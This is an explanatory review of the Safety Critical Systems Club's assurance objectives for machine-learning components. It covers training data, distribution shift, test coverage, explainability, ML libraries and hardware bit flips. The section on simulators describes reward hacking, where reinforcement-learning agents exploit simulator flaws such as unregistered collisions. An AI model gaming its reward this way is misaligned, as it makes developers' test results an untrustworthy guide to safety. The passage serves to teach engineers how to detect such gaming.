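A self-driving car may rely on lane markings, which makes them look like an interacting item. They also look like part of the environment, because a highway authority paints and maintains them. The club mentions this example and says that long discussions about it should not be critical to a safety argument.

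The choice of label affects which questions a developer sees first. PLT2-3, under interacting items, requires the platform to stay safe when an item is unavailable or unreliable, which leads a developer directly to consider worn or missing lines. PLT4-1, under environment, requires only that developers identify and understand the relevant elements, though its guidance covers unexpected situations as well as normal ones. A careful developer would therefore consider missing lines under either label, so the club is probably right that the label matters little.

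A carmaker knows how its own cars behave, so the club treats them as interacting items when they meet on the road. A developer can treat other makers' cars the same way if the industry has a standard for sharing information. Without one, manufacturers may not want to reveal how their systems work. A regulator could collect the details in confidence and test the vehicles together in simulation, but the club acknowledges this would be a heavy burden. Alternatively, each manufacturer could treat other makers' cars as essentially unpredictable, and therefore as part of the environment.

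In the club's examples, each computation has a fairly narrow job, such as planning a route. The definitions still work if a single network takes in camera images and produces steering commands. The network and its processor are the computation, the checks around them are the architecture, and the car is the platform. But the architecture has less to check. Engineers can inspect a list of detected pedestrians or a proposed route when the components are separate, but here they have only the images and a steering angle. A simple check could reject a violent turn at high speed, but it could not identify a gentle turn towards a pedestrian unless it had its own way to detect pedestrians.

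The computation and platform levels also become more alike. The network's requirement is now close to "drive safely", so its developers cannot test it adequately by comparing its outputs with labelled images. A small steering error changes what the camera sees next, and the errors can build up. The developers would have to test the network driving in a simulator or on a closed road, which is how the group expects developers to start verifying a whole platform.

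**A language model that plans for a robot.** Imagine a robot whose language model receives the request "clear the table" and produces a list of steps, which conventional software then carries out. The model is a computation, a program that blocks forbidden steps is part of the architecture, and the robot is the platform. Three features of this arrangement fit less neatly:

- The developer may write some of the robot's requirements, such as "never carry knives near a child", directly into the model's instructions. A platform-level requirement then becomes part of a computation's input.
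- The model may decide during use which other components to call. It would then be doing part of the architecture's job, and engineers could not review every arrangement in advance.
- The model may run on another company's servers. It is then a computation but also resembles an interacting item, since the robot needs it and it is not physically part of the robot. PLT2-3 would require the robot to stay safe if the connection failed.

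If a developer changes the model's instructions after the robot has entered use, the robot's behaviour may change considerably, even though the trained network and supporting software stay the same. The Safety Critical Systems Club is concerned with adaptations because they change a computation's behaviour and can undermine the safety argument. By that reasoning, a developer should treat new instructions as an adaptation.

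### Whether the overlap matters

The objectives also overlap. COM1-4 covers distribution shift, a meaningful difference between the inputs met in use and the data used in development. The closely related ARC1-2 covers single inputs that the training data do not support. The group expects developers to detect distribution shift at the computation level and respond to it at the other levels. Yet when it compared its computation level with Burton's argument, it assigned his goal on distribution shift to the other levels. In its survey of platform frameworks, it assigned data recording to the computation level, although the architecture level has a projection for recording and supplying information. Other developers are likely to have the same trouble keeping the levels apart.

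The Safety Critical Systems Club presents the levels "purely as a tool" for finding objectives, and never meant to keep the levels separate. It says that projections need not be independent of one another, and an objective can apply beyond the projection it came from. Developers may rearrange the objectives to suit their own architecture, development process or organisation, as long as they provide evidence for them.

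This answers the complaint about duplication well. Looking at distribution shift from two viewpoints takes some extra effort, but one set of test results can support both objectives, and a developer who forgets the problem at one level may remember it at the other. The answer is weaker for problems that arise between levels, like the mismatch in pre-processing. The club lists integration as a known issue because the 2022 edition provides little information on combining pieces of software with each other or with hardware.

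The levels gained a use beyond search in 2022, when the club added its guidance on criticality. Developers who tailor the objectives now have to grade each computation, architecture and platform separately and justify how the grades relate, which requires first deciding where one level stops and the next begins. This is fairly easy for a route planner surrounded by independent checks. In the network that turns camera images into steering commands, almost any error can affect the whole car, so the network's grade will be close to the car's unless the developer adds a check that can perceive the road independently.

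## Computation-level objectives for training data and performance

The Safety Critical Systems Club's illustrative scheme has two grades. "Basic" suits a computation of very low criticality, such as one with a trusted monitor, and "Very High" is a plausible maximum. The table gives example evidence for the ten objectives on data and performance. An eleventh, COM2-7, applies when a developer maintains several variants of one algorithm.

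| Objective | Wording | Evidence at "Basic" | Further evidence at "Very High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| COM1-1 | Data is acquired and controlled appropriately | Record of how developers collected the data | Verification of the collection software |
| COM1-2 | Pre-processing methods do not introduce errors | Documentation of the software | Tests against defined requirements |
| COM1-3 | Data captures the required algorithm behaviour | Checks on typical samples | Checks on outliers and rare events |
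| COM1-4 | Adverse effects arising from distribution shift are protected against | A way to detect shift over many inputs | Detection on single inputs, with tests of the detector |
| COM2-1 | Functional requirements imposed on the algorithm are defined and satisfied | Test results | Tests by an independent party |
| COM2-2 | Non-functional requirements imposed on the algorithm are defined and satisfied | Test results | Tests by an independent party |
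| COM2-3 | Algorithm performance is measured objectively | Common measures such as accuracy | Results on an independent data set |
| COM2-4 | Performance boundaries are established and complied with | Checks on the limits of the data | Expert review of gaps in the data |
| COM2-5 | The algorithm is verified with an appropriate level of coverage | Coverage of inputs expected in use | Coverage of failures, attacks and the algorithm's internals |
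| COM2-6 | The test environment is appropriate | Verification of the test environment | Validation against the real world |

The club has less confidence in these lists than in the objectives themselves.

### Collecting, labelling and preparing data

If a developer cannot say where the data came from, an assessor has little reason to trust a network trained on it. To meet COM1-1, developers ideally follow a documented collection process that records conditions such as the weather, and formally manage changes to that process. They also keep the data under configuration management, which protects it from accidental or unauthorised changes. Data from another organisation needs extra checks, because someone may have tampered with it or used a common term differently, such as "speed" to mean airspeed rather than ground speed. The SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance*, written by another of the club's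 working groups, covers general practice in managing data.

Labels can be uncertain even when the images are good. The Safety Critical Systems Club gives the example of a person walking next to a bicycle, whom one labeller might call a pedestrian and another a cyclist. It expects developers to analyse and quantify this uncertainty. They could ask several people to label the same images and record how often they disagree, or use automated methods to find labels that are probably wrong. Disagreement can also be systematic. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), the choice of annotators can favour some perspectives over others without developers noticing, and developers should treat this as a safety concern.

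Label errors also limit what a test can show. If 2% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect network will appear to make mistakes on 2% of the images. A network that has learned the labellers' mistakes will look better than it is. With these labels, a developer cannot show that the error rate is below 3 in 10,000, however many images they test.

Mistakes in pre-processing, the subject of COM1-2, can spoil good data. For the landing drone described earlier, a program might replace each missing altimeter reading with zero, so the network would learn from records in which a drone in flight appears to be on the ground. Pre-processing programs are usually conventional software, so developers can use conventional assurance methods. The club compares these programs to software development tools, which aviation engineers assess more strictly if the tools can introduce an error than if they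 can only fail to detect one. It also expects developers to keep the raw data so they can repeat the pre-processing if they find a mistake.

In reinforcement learning the agent generates its own data, so meeting COM1-1 depends on whether it has tried enough actions in enough states. If rewards are partly random, it has to try the same action in the same state several times.

### Whether the data captures the required behaviour

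COM1-3 requires an argument that a particular data set suits a particular behaviour, because even carefully collected data may be wrong for the task. Developers can start by plotting how each feature varies and how pairs of features relate, then review typical and unusual samples with experts in the field. The University of York calls the corresponding property relevance, and gives the example of a data set of only German road signs, which would not be relevant to a system meant for another country. However, the Safety Critical Systems Club suggests that adding signs from the rest of the world to the training data might make a network for British signs more robust.

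If one pedestrian in 2,000 uses a wheelchair, a random sample of 10,000 pedestrians will contain about five wheelchair users, which is too few to train or test on. Developers therefore need to cover rare cases deliberately, perhaps by collecting or generating extra examples. The training data will then differ from reality by design, so a simple comparison of the two will show a difference even when nothing has gone wrong.

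### Types of distribution shift

Let x be an input and y its correct answer. P_dev(x, y) is the probability of meeting that pair in development, and P_use(x, y) the probability of meeting it in use. Distribution shift means that the two differ. Since P(x, y) = P(x) P(y ∣ x) = P(y) P(x ∣ y), there are three main ways in which this can happen:

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example in the diagnosis application |
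|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P_dev(x) ≠ P_use(x) | P(y ∣ x) | A new scanner produces darker images |
| Label shift | P_dev(y) ≠ P_use(y) | P(x ∣ y) | A specialist clinic sees more patients with cancer |
| Concept shift | P_dev(y ∣ x) ≠ P_use(y ∣ x) | Often P(x) | Doctors adopt a new definition of "malignant" |

Sources use the term "distributional shift" differently. The web page *Distributional shift* uses it only for changes in the inputs or classes and treats concept shift separately. Its example of concept shift is an online shop whose customers buy differently as the economy changes, although the shop's data do not record the state of the economy.

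Developers who know the new proportions can correct for label shift by multiplying the network's probability for each answer by P_use(y) / P_dev(y), then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose 10% of the scans in development were malignant, and the network gives a new scan a 50% chance of being malignant. If only 1% of scans in a screening programme are malignant, the corrected probability is about 8%.

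*Available Guardrails* (2026) examined classifiers that may decline to answer. When 30% of requests fell outside a classifier's scope, its accuracy on the requests it answered dropped to 75.3%. Exact reweighting raised this to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests. Concept shift was harder to deal with. If P(x) stays the same, the inputs don't reveal the shift, so developers need fresh labels. Even then, monitoring detected a shift of 2.5% severity only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes. At 10% severity, the classifier declined every request after recalibration.

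### Detecting a shift

A typical detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it looks and raises an alarm above some threshold t. Suppose that scores for familiar images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that scores for shifted images have the same spread but a mean of 2. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then:

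- False-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)
- Miss rate = Φ(t − 2)

| Threshold t | False alarms on familiar images | Missed shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 84.1% |

No threshold makes both errors rare. With t = 2, a camera taking ten pictures a second would cause a false alarm about every four seconds and still miss half the shifted images.

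Detectors in recent tests did much worse than this. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others. On one of these, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. They then tried six methods of detecting the shift from a single image. A shifted image scored higher than a familiar one 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When set to catch 95% of shifted images, the methods also flagged 83% to 88% of familiar ones.

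Detectors that look at a batch of images can do better because averaging reduces noise. If shifted images score only half a standard deviation higher on average, a single score is weak evidence of a shift. Averaging 16 independent scores cuts the standard deviation to a quarter, so the same gap becomes two standard deviations, as in the table above. Almansour and Tonguz found that detection generally improved as they increased the batch from 16 to 64 images, although one method already worked well at 16. They counted detections only in shifted batches, so their results do not show how often the methods raise false alarms. The platform also has to wait for the batch to fill, so such a detector may detect a change of season but miss a few seconds of glare.

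Developers cannot tell from an alarm how much the shift matters. The Safety Critical Systems Club notes that test data can differ statistically from training data without any visible effect on performance. Performance can also suffer when the distribution has not changed. For example, if a technician fits an accelerometer backwards and its readings are symmetric about zero, their distribution stays the same even though their signs are reversed.

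Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the same distribution shift may come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the inputs. They reproduced both kinds of change on data with known labels to estimate how well a model was currently performing and how much a repair would help. In experiments on real data with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

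A developer can therefore meet the "Basic" level of COM1-4 with available tools. The "Very High" level includes detecting shift on single inputs and testing the detector, and those tests may well show that the detector is inadequate. If they do, the safety argument would have to rely more on limiting where the platform operates.

### Requirements and measures of performance

COM2-1 and COM2-2 cover what the wider system needs from the computation. For example, the diagnosis network might have a functional requirement to give a probability for each possible diagnosis and a non-functional requirement to answer within two seconds. Conventional tests can check both, but the requirements do not break down into low-level requirements, so the Safety Critical Systems Club recommends adding tests that engineers usually run on whole systems. Timing is often fairly easy to establish for a neural network,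 but a route planner may take much longer on some routes than on others.

COM2-3 covers how developers measure performance. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, can mislead when one class is much larger than the others. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test scans are malignant. Network A classifies every scan as benign. Network B finds 90 of the malignant scans but also wrongly flags 297 benign ones.

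| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: correct answers / all scans | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Recall: malignant scans found / all malignant scans | 0% | 90% |
| Precision: malignant scans found / all scans called malignant | Undefined | 23.3% |

Network A is useless despite its higher accuracy, and recall shows this. However, recall is measured on only 100 scans, so the 95% confidence interval for Network B's recall runs from about 83% to 94%. Precision depends on how common the disease is. On a test set with equal numbers of malignant and benign scans, Network B's precision would be about 97%, even though its error rates on each kind of scan would be the same. Developers who balance their test data therefore cannot expect the same precision in the hospital.

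A network can score well on all these measures for the wrong reason. In shortcut learning, it relies on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but probably won't in use. For example, if most of the malignant scans came from one hospital, whose scanner prints a small mark in the corner, the network could learn to look for the mark. If developers set aside some of the same scans for testing, the mark will be there too and the results will look excellent. Scans from a different hospital would expose the problem, which is why the club sees a benefit in an entirely independent data set despite the cost. If developers need a network to analyse images as a person would, the club says they should state this as a non-functional requirement under COM2-2.

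The independence of test data from training data is becoming harder to guarantee. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* observes that as models train on more of the internet, their training data may already include the test examples. Developers can look for signs of this contamination and check when each test example became public.

Measured performance applies only to inputs similar to those in the data, and COM2-4 requires developers to establish the limits of what the data covers. The Safety Critical Systems Club illustrates the difficulty with a well-known data set of iris flowers. The width and length of a very wide, very short petal might each fall within the recorded range, but no iris has such a petal, so nobody should expect a sensible answer for it. Developers therefore have to examine combinations of features. At "Very High", they would also ask experts whether a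 gap in the data exists because such examples don't occur in nature or because too little data was collected. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs in use is a task for the architecture level.

### Coverage in conventional software

COM2-5 requires objective evidence that developers have done enough testing. For conventional software, this evidence comes partly from code coverage. Take a program that brakes if an object is ahead (A) and the object is either near (B) or approaching fast (C), or A and (B or C) for short:

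| Test | A | B | C | Should the car brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Branch coverage requires each decision to evaluate to both true and false, so tests 1 and 2 are enough. Both would still pass if the programmer forgot condition C. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests that show each condition changing the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 2 do this for A, tests 1 and 3 for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C, so test 4 would reveal the missing condition.

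### Neuron coverage and faults

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a similar measure for neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input:

NC(T) = |{n : output of neuron n on x > t, for some x in T}| / N

where T is the test set and N the number of neurons. With 10,000 images of handwritten digits, coverage reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three different networks. Yet *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs were enough for almost 100%. A score therefore means little without the network and threshold behind it.

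Coverage is useful to a safety case only if tests with higher coverage find more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) grouped a network's wrong answers into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. To check this grouping, the researchers retrained a network on part of one cluster, which raised its accuracy to 67% on the rest of that cluster but only 28% on the others. They then drew random test sets of 100 to 1,000 images and compared coverage with the number of faults found. Across four networks and five test-set sizes, the correlation between neuron coverage and faults was statistically significant in two of twenty cases, when chance alone would produce about one. A measure of how much the images differed from one another did better, with modest correlations between 0.25 and 0.39.

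Deliberately increasing neuron coverage can be harmful. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that test suites with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects and that their inputs were less natural.

More elaborate measures have had some success. Sun, Huang and colleagues, who included Ashmore of the working group, designed four criteria inspired by MC/DC and used them to generate inputs that exposed undesired behaviour. However, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that such successes probably come from the search for adversarial inputs rather than from high coverage. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues confirmed that coverage-driven testing was less effective than methods that follow the network's gradients. One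 of their results favours coverage, because retraining with the gradient methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven testing had found. The two approaches may therefore find different kinds of defect.

Recent work has not settled how to measure how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading coverage measure based on the variance of neuron outputs. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so extra testing appears to reduce coverage. The measure's designers avoided this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.4% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so developers cannot use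 it to decide when to stop testing. A 2025 survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, concludes that current coverage measures often correlate only weakly with error detection. Most of the studies it covers used small image collections, so there is less evidence about the networks in cars.

Developers can tell from low neuron coverage that their tests have left part of a network unused, but high coverage is weak evidence that few faults remain.

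### Coverage of scenarios

The Safety Critical Systems Club expects developers to consider coverage of the inputs as well as the network's internals. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl likewise say in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that using both kinds of measure gives more assurance. One approach to covering inputs is to describe driving scenarios by characteristics such as weather, road type and traffic, then cover combinations of them. Four characteristics with three values each give 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen scenarios can include every pair of values. Those nine could still miss a fault that appears only when rain, darkness and heavy traffic occur together. Covering every group of three values would catch that fault if the list included all three characteristics, but it would require more tests.

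The club also recommends testing the opposite of a requirement. Tests of a pedestrian detector should include images that definitely contain no pedestrians, as well as images that clearly or possibly contain them.

### Simulators and reward hacking

COM2-6 covers the equipment, software and test cases that produce the test results. Developers often test in a simulator because it is cheaper and safer than a road, and Bloomfield and colleagues base part of their argument template for a learned sensor on a mixture of real and simulated trials. Someone then has to show that the simulator is realistic enough for the purpose. For example, developers could compare stopping distances for the same braking manoeuvres on a track and in the simulator. A close match would support the simulator's model of the brakes, but it would not show that the simulated camera images of pedestrians are realistic. If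 the simulated images are too clean, moving from the simulator to the road is itself a covariate shift.

In reinforcement learning, the agent may exploit inaccuracies in the simulator, because training favours whatever earns the most reward. This is called reward hacking. For example, if a simulator fails to register light collisions, an agent may learn to push past other cars. The Safety Critical Systems Club assigns errors where the environment returns the wrong reward to objective COM1-3. Objective COM2-3 covers rewards that the simulator calculates correctly but that encourage the wrong behaviour, such as points for distance, which might lead an agent to keep circling a roundabout.

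Tests in the same simulator would not reveal the first problem, since the agent would still score well. The club suggests training in one simulator and evaluating in another, much as developers keep separate data for supervised learning, but warns that maintaining two would be expensive and that comparing their results would be difficult. The second simulator helps only if it does not share the first one's flaws, so developers would still need some real trials. Alternatively, the club suggests making the agent's behaviour explainable, so that engineers can see why it scores well.

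## Computation-level objectives for algorithm, software and hardware

Seven further objectives cover the choice of a suitable kind of algorithm and whether the software and chips in the finished product run it correctly, because good data and test results do not show either. The table gives example evidence for them from the same two-grade scheme. An eighth objective, COM3-4, concerns incident analysis.

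| Objective | Wording | Evidence at "Basic" | Further evidence at "Very High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| COM3-1 | An appropriate algorithm type is used | Theoretical arguments for the choice | Experiments on algorithm types and settings |
| COM3-2 | Typical errors are identified and protected against | Protection against over-fitting | Protection against data leakage and other errors |
| COM3-3 | The algorithm's behaviour is explainable | Explanations for single inputs | Explanations for groups of inputs |
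| COM4-1 | The software is developed and maintained using appropriate standards | DO-178C, Level D | DO-178C, Level A |
| COM4-2 | Software misbehaviour does not result in incorrect outputs from the algorithm | Stored inputs and expected outputs for self-tests | Checks for errors such as numeric overflow |
| COM5-1 | Appropriate computational hardware standards are employed | DO-254, Level D | DO-254, Level A |
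| COM5-2 | Hardware misbehaviour does not result in incorrect outputs from the algorithm | Hardware suited to its surroundings | Robustness to bit flips and shared workloads |

DO-254 is the counterpart of DO-178C for aircraft electronics. In both, Level A is the most demanding level.

### Choosing an algorithm and its settings

Under COM3-1, the Safety Critical Systems Club expects developers to support their choice of algorithm with theoretical arguments, such as published evidence that convolutional networks classify images well, and probably also with experiments that compare several algorithms on the task. Developers may not choose an algorithm arbitrarily or only because they know it well.

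Developers also have to justify the hyper-parameters, the settings that control training, such as the number of layers in a network. Picking the best of many settings can make a network look more accurate than it is. Suppose developers train 20 versions of the diagnosis network, each with a true error rate of 5%, and test them all on the same 1,000 scans. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. If the networks' mistakes are unrelated, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will on average be about 1.9 standard errors below the true rate, or about 3.7%. The developers therefore need fresh scans to measure the chosen network's error rate.

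Developers must also justify the loss function. A standard loss function penalises a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. If the hospital considers a missed cancer 20 times as harmful, developers can multiply the loss on malignant scans by 20, but an assessor may ask where that number came from. In reinforcement learning, developers must justify how they describe the agent's states and actions. For example, if the state description contains no information about whether the road is wet, the agent cannot learn to brake earlier in the rain.

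### Over-fitting, data leakage and label errors

The club acknowledges that engineers know much less about typical errors in learned algorithms than about those in conventional safety software. One typical error is over-fitting, where the algorithm memorises the training examples. The usual symptom is much better results on training data than on test data. Groups of neurons that respond to only one class may be another sign.

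Data leakage, in which the algorithm has access to information it should not have, can hide that gap. Suppose a hospital supplies five scans from each of 2,000 patients, and developers put a random 80% of the scans in the training set. For any test scan, the chance that none of the patient's other four scans is in the training set is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Almost every test scan therefore comes from a patient who also has scans in the training set, and a network that recognises patients will do well. Developers can prevent this by putting all of a patient's scans in the same set.

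The club's scheme requires protection against leakage only at "Very High". This seems too lenient, because test results are also the main evidence of performance at "Basic", and leakage can make them worthless.

Some methods for finding label errors compare each label with the prediction of a network that did not train on that example. If scans labelled malignant receive an average predicted probability of malignancy of 80%, a scan labelled benign that receives 93% may be mislabelled. An expert should review the label and correct it if necessary, since the scan may be an unusual but correctly labelled case.

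### Explaining one output and explaining behaviour in general

COM3-3 addresses the lack of traceable requirements in learned components. Engineers can follow a network's arithmetic but may still not know why it leads to desirable behaviour. The European aviation regulator, EASA, also includes explainability in its guidance on AI assurance.

Many methods explain a single output of a neural network. One hides different patches of a medical scan, records how the network's answer changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights show which patches pushed the answer towards "malignant". Another produces a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the answer.

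A safety case needs to cover all the inputs the network may meet. The Safety Critical Systems Club warns that explanations of even a large number of individual cases cannot explain behaviour in general, because many learned algorithms are non-linear. A short calculation shows the difficulty. Let f(x) be a network's output, and suppose developers explain it at m inputs z₁, …, zₘ by giving its gradient, which describes how the output responds to small changes. Now consider a second function:

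g(x) = f(x) + c ‖x − z₁‖² ‖x − z₂‖² … ‖x − zₘ‖²

The added term is zero at each zᵢ, and so is its gradient, because the distance is squared. The two functions therefore have the same outputs and explanations at all m inputs. They differ everywhere else, and we can make the difference as large as we like by increasing c.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result for tabular data. It defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction had left possible. For several popular methods, no finite number of explanations is informative if the function can be arbitrarily complex. Explanations become informative when people know that the function is simple, for instance that it is a shallow decision tree or has small gradients and curvature, which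 would limit c in the example above. The theorem is about what explanations rule out with certainty, so many consistent explanations might still make a conclusion more probable.

Even at "Very High", the club's scheme requires only explanations that cover groups of inputs. By the club's reasoning, these do not explain behaviour in general. Researchers have since developed methods that examine a whole network. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes one that builds a searchable database of the network's neurons and links them to training data, so that engineers can look up which concepts the network has learned.

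### Whether explanations count as safety evidence

Some knowledge of how a network reaches its answers would help a safety case where testing falls short. Developers cannot run enough tests to support the most demanding safety targets, and tests can miss a shortcut the network has learned if the test data contain it too. These limits count against the view that safety cases do not need explanations. That view compares a well-tested network to a drug that doctors prescribe because it has passed clinical trials, even when nobody fully understands how it works.

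Critics reply that explanations do not reliably provide such knowledge. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which brain scans, analysed with standard statistics, appeared to show a dead fish responding to human emotions. The paper collects similar results from AI, in which several kinds of explanation method produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, even though these networks had learned nothing that could be explained.

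Explanations can also conflict. In *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), Spieker, Betten and colleagues trained sets of equally accurate models to predict actions in real driving scenes and found that their explanations disagreed significantly. Some disagreement is legitimate, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways, but a developer who retrains a network cannot assume that the old explanations still apply. A model that produces its own reasons can also get them wrong. In one example from *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026), a driving model correctly predicted a right turn but gave the reason "no lane on the right".

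An explanation's quality may depend on the data developers test it on. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) tested explanations for one pedestrian detector on two sets of driving videos. The test removes the parts of an image that an explanation marks as important and measures how the detector responds. The scores correlated strongly with the detector's initial confidence (0.70 to 0.82), but they still differed between the two sets of videos after the researchers controlled for confidence.

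Even a faithful explanation is useful only if people interpret it properly. Participants in *When more precision is worse* (2026), a study connected with railway safety, did not seem to care whether an explanation suggested that a model had used the background of a scene. An assessor would want to notice this, because reliance on the background is a common form of shortcut learning.

Outside assessors may be unable to check a model's explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who sees only inputs, outputs and explanations. Each explanation describes the model within some region around an input, so the auditor needs other examples from that region to check it. The number of examples required grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of the data that falls in the smallest region. In one simple case with d-dimensional data,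 a reasonably accurate linear explanation can cover at most 3^(1−d) of the data. For d = 20, this is less than one example in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. A regulator could demand this access, but a carmaker that buys its detector from a supplier may not have it.

Defenders of explainability accept many of these limits. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that explanations are useful simplifications if researchers validate them properly, as in other sciences. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) gives a practical example. Its analysis of learned concepts revealed that driving models often relied on correlations with no sensible causal basis. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* built explanations into a safety argument for software that helps doctors decide when to take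 patients off a ventilator. It concluded that the explanations were valuable but not sufficient to assure safety.

The evidence supports using explanations to find faults more than to show that there are none. Suppose a saliency map highlights the mark that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner of each image. Developers can paint over the mark on a few hundred scans, and if the diagnoses change, they have confirmed a shortcut without relying on the map. If the maps highlight the tumour instead, the network may still use something else on other scans. Developers who want to cite such maps should at least repeat the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. If those maps look equally convincing, the originals are not evidence of what the network learned.

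Developers can also explain when a component is reliable rather than how it works. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) trained an interpretable monitor to identify the conditions in which a perception component performs well, and used the monitor in an assurance case. Engineers can check a rule such as "unreliable in heavy rain at night" directly against test results.

### Machine-learning libraries

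Most developers build networks with an existing library of code for training and running them. Under COM4-1, software should follow appropriate standards, but the people who write these libraries do not generally follow standards as rigorous as DO-178C. Faults in the libraries can also be hard to notice. Training often involves random choices, so a bug may not recur in the next run, and developers judge success statistically. If a bug reduces a network's accuracy from 97% to 95%, the network still appears to work.

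Engineers call software with an unknown or doubtful history "software of uncertain pedigree". They can often use it safely by confining it to a protected environment and monitoring all its inputs and outputs. A unit converter, for example, might be easy to confine because a simple check can verify each result. The Safety Critical Systems Club says this approach does not work for a machine-learning library because the library is too pervasive. The library carries out the calculations in every layer of the network, so confining it would mean confining almost the whole computation. The monitor would then have to judge whether the network's final output, such as a diagnosis, was correct.

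The club suggests three alternatives:

- **Gather evidence for the part used.** A finished image classifier may need only a few operations, such as multiplication, addition and taking a maximum. Developers can test these thoroughly, but must also show that the rest of the library cannot interfere.
- **Compare independent libraries.** Developers can run the same weights and images through two libraries and investigate any difference larger than rounding would explain. This will miss faults that both share, which is more likely if both call the same routines from a chip manufacturer.
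- **Re-implement the algorithm.** Developers can experiment with a library, then rewrite only the chosen algorithm to a safety standard. This gives them the most control but requires the most work.

Re-implementation is most practical for the code that runs the finished network, which is usually much smaller than the code that trains it. The weights may still come from the original library. A training bug that leads to poor weights should show up when developers test the finished network, provided that the test software is sound. A bug in the code that runs in the car might not appear until after testing, for instance on an unusual input. Developers who can't re-implement everything should therefore start with the code that runs the network.

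COM4-2 concerns software that goes wrong in use. Because a network can fail silently, the club suggests a built-in test that runs stored inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For example, if a stored scan scored 0.93 at release and scores 0.41 today, something has changed. Passing the test shows only that the computation still works on those inputs.

### Bit flips

Radiation can flip a bit in a chip's memory from 0 to 1 or back, an event that engineers call a single event upset. COM5-2 requires protection against this. The damage depends on which bit flips and how the chip stores its numbers. In the common 32-bit format, a number consists of a sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode an integer e, and 23 fraction bits that encode a fraction m:

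value = (−1)ˢ × (1 + m) × 2^(e − 127)

A weight of 0.5 has s = 0, m = 0 and e = 126, which is 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, so the weight becomes 2¹²⁷. Other flips do much less harm:

| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Last exponent bit | 1 |
| First exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

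A weight of 1.7 × 10³⁸ will swamp every other term in its neuron's sum. If the incoming signal is 2 or more, the product exceeds the largest number the format can hold, and the chip records it as infinity. If the signal is zero, the product is still zero, so a built-in test may miss the fault, which may then appear only on a later image.

Networks that store each weight as an index into a table of permitted values appear to be more robust to random bit flips. If every value in the table lies between −1 and 1, a flipped bit in an index can only select another value in that range. A flip in the table could still affect many weights at once. Developers can also use error-correcting memory, check the stored weights against a checksum, or reject any weight outside the range they found after training.

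### Differences between chips and between runs

Under COM5-1, hardware should meet appropriate standards, which are harder to apply to novel or complex chips. Many networks run on graphics processors, which do thousands of calculations in parallel and can give slightly different results each time, even if the algorithm involves no random choices. One reason is that rounding makes the order of addition matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001 and rounds it down. But (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1. If parallel calculations finish in a different order, the total may change.

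The differences are usually tiny, but they can change a decision when a score is very close to its threshold. They can also build up during training, so two runs with identical data and settings may produce different networks. Developers can often force a fixed order, though this slows the computation somewhat. Otherwise, they need to show that the variation is harmless.

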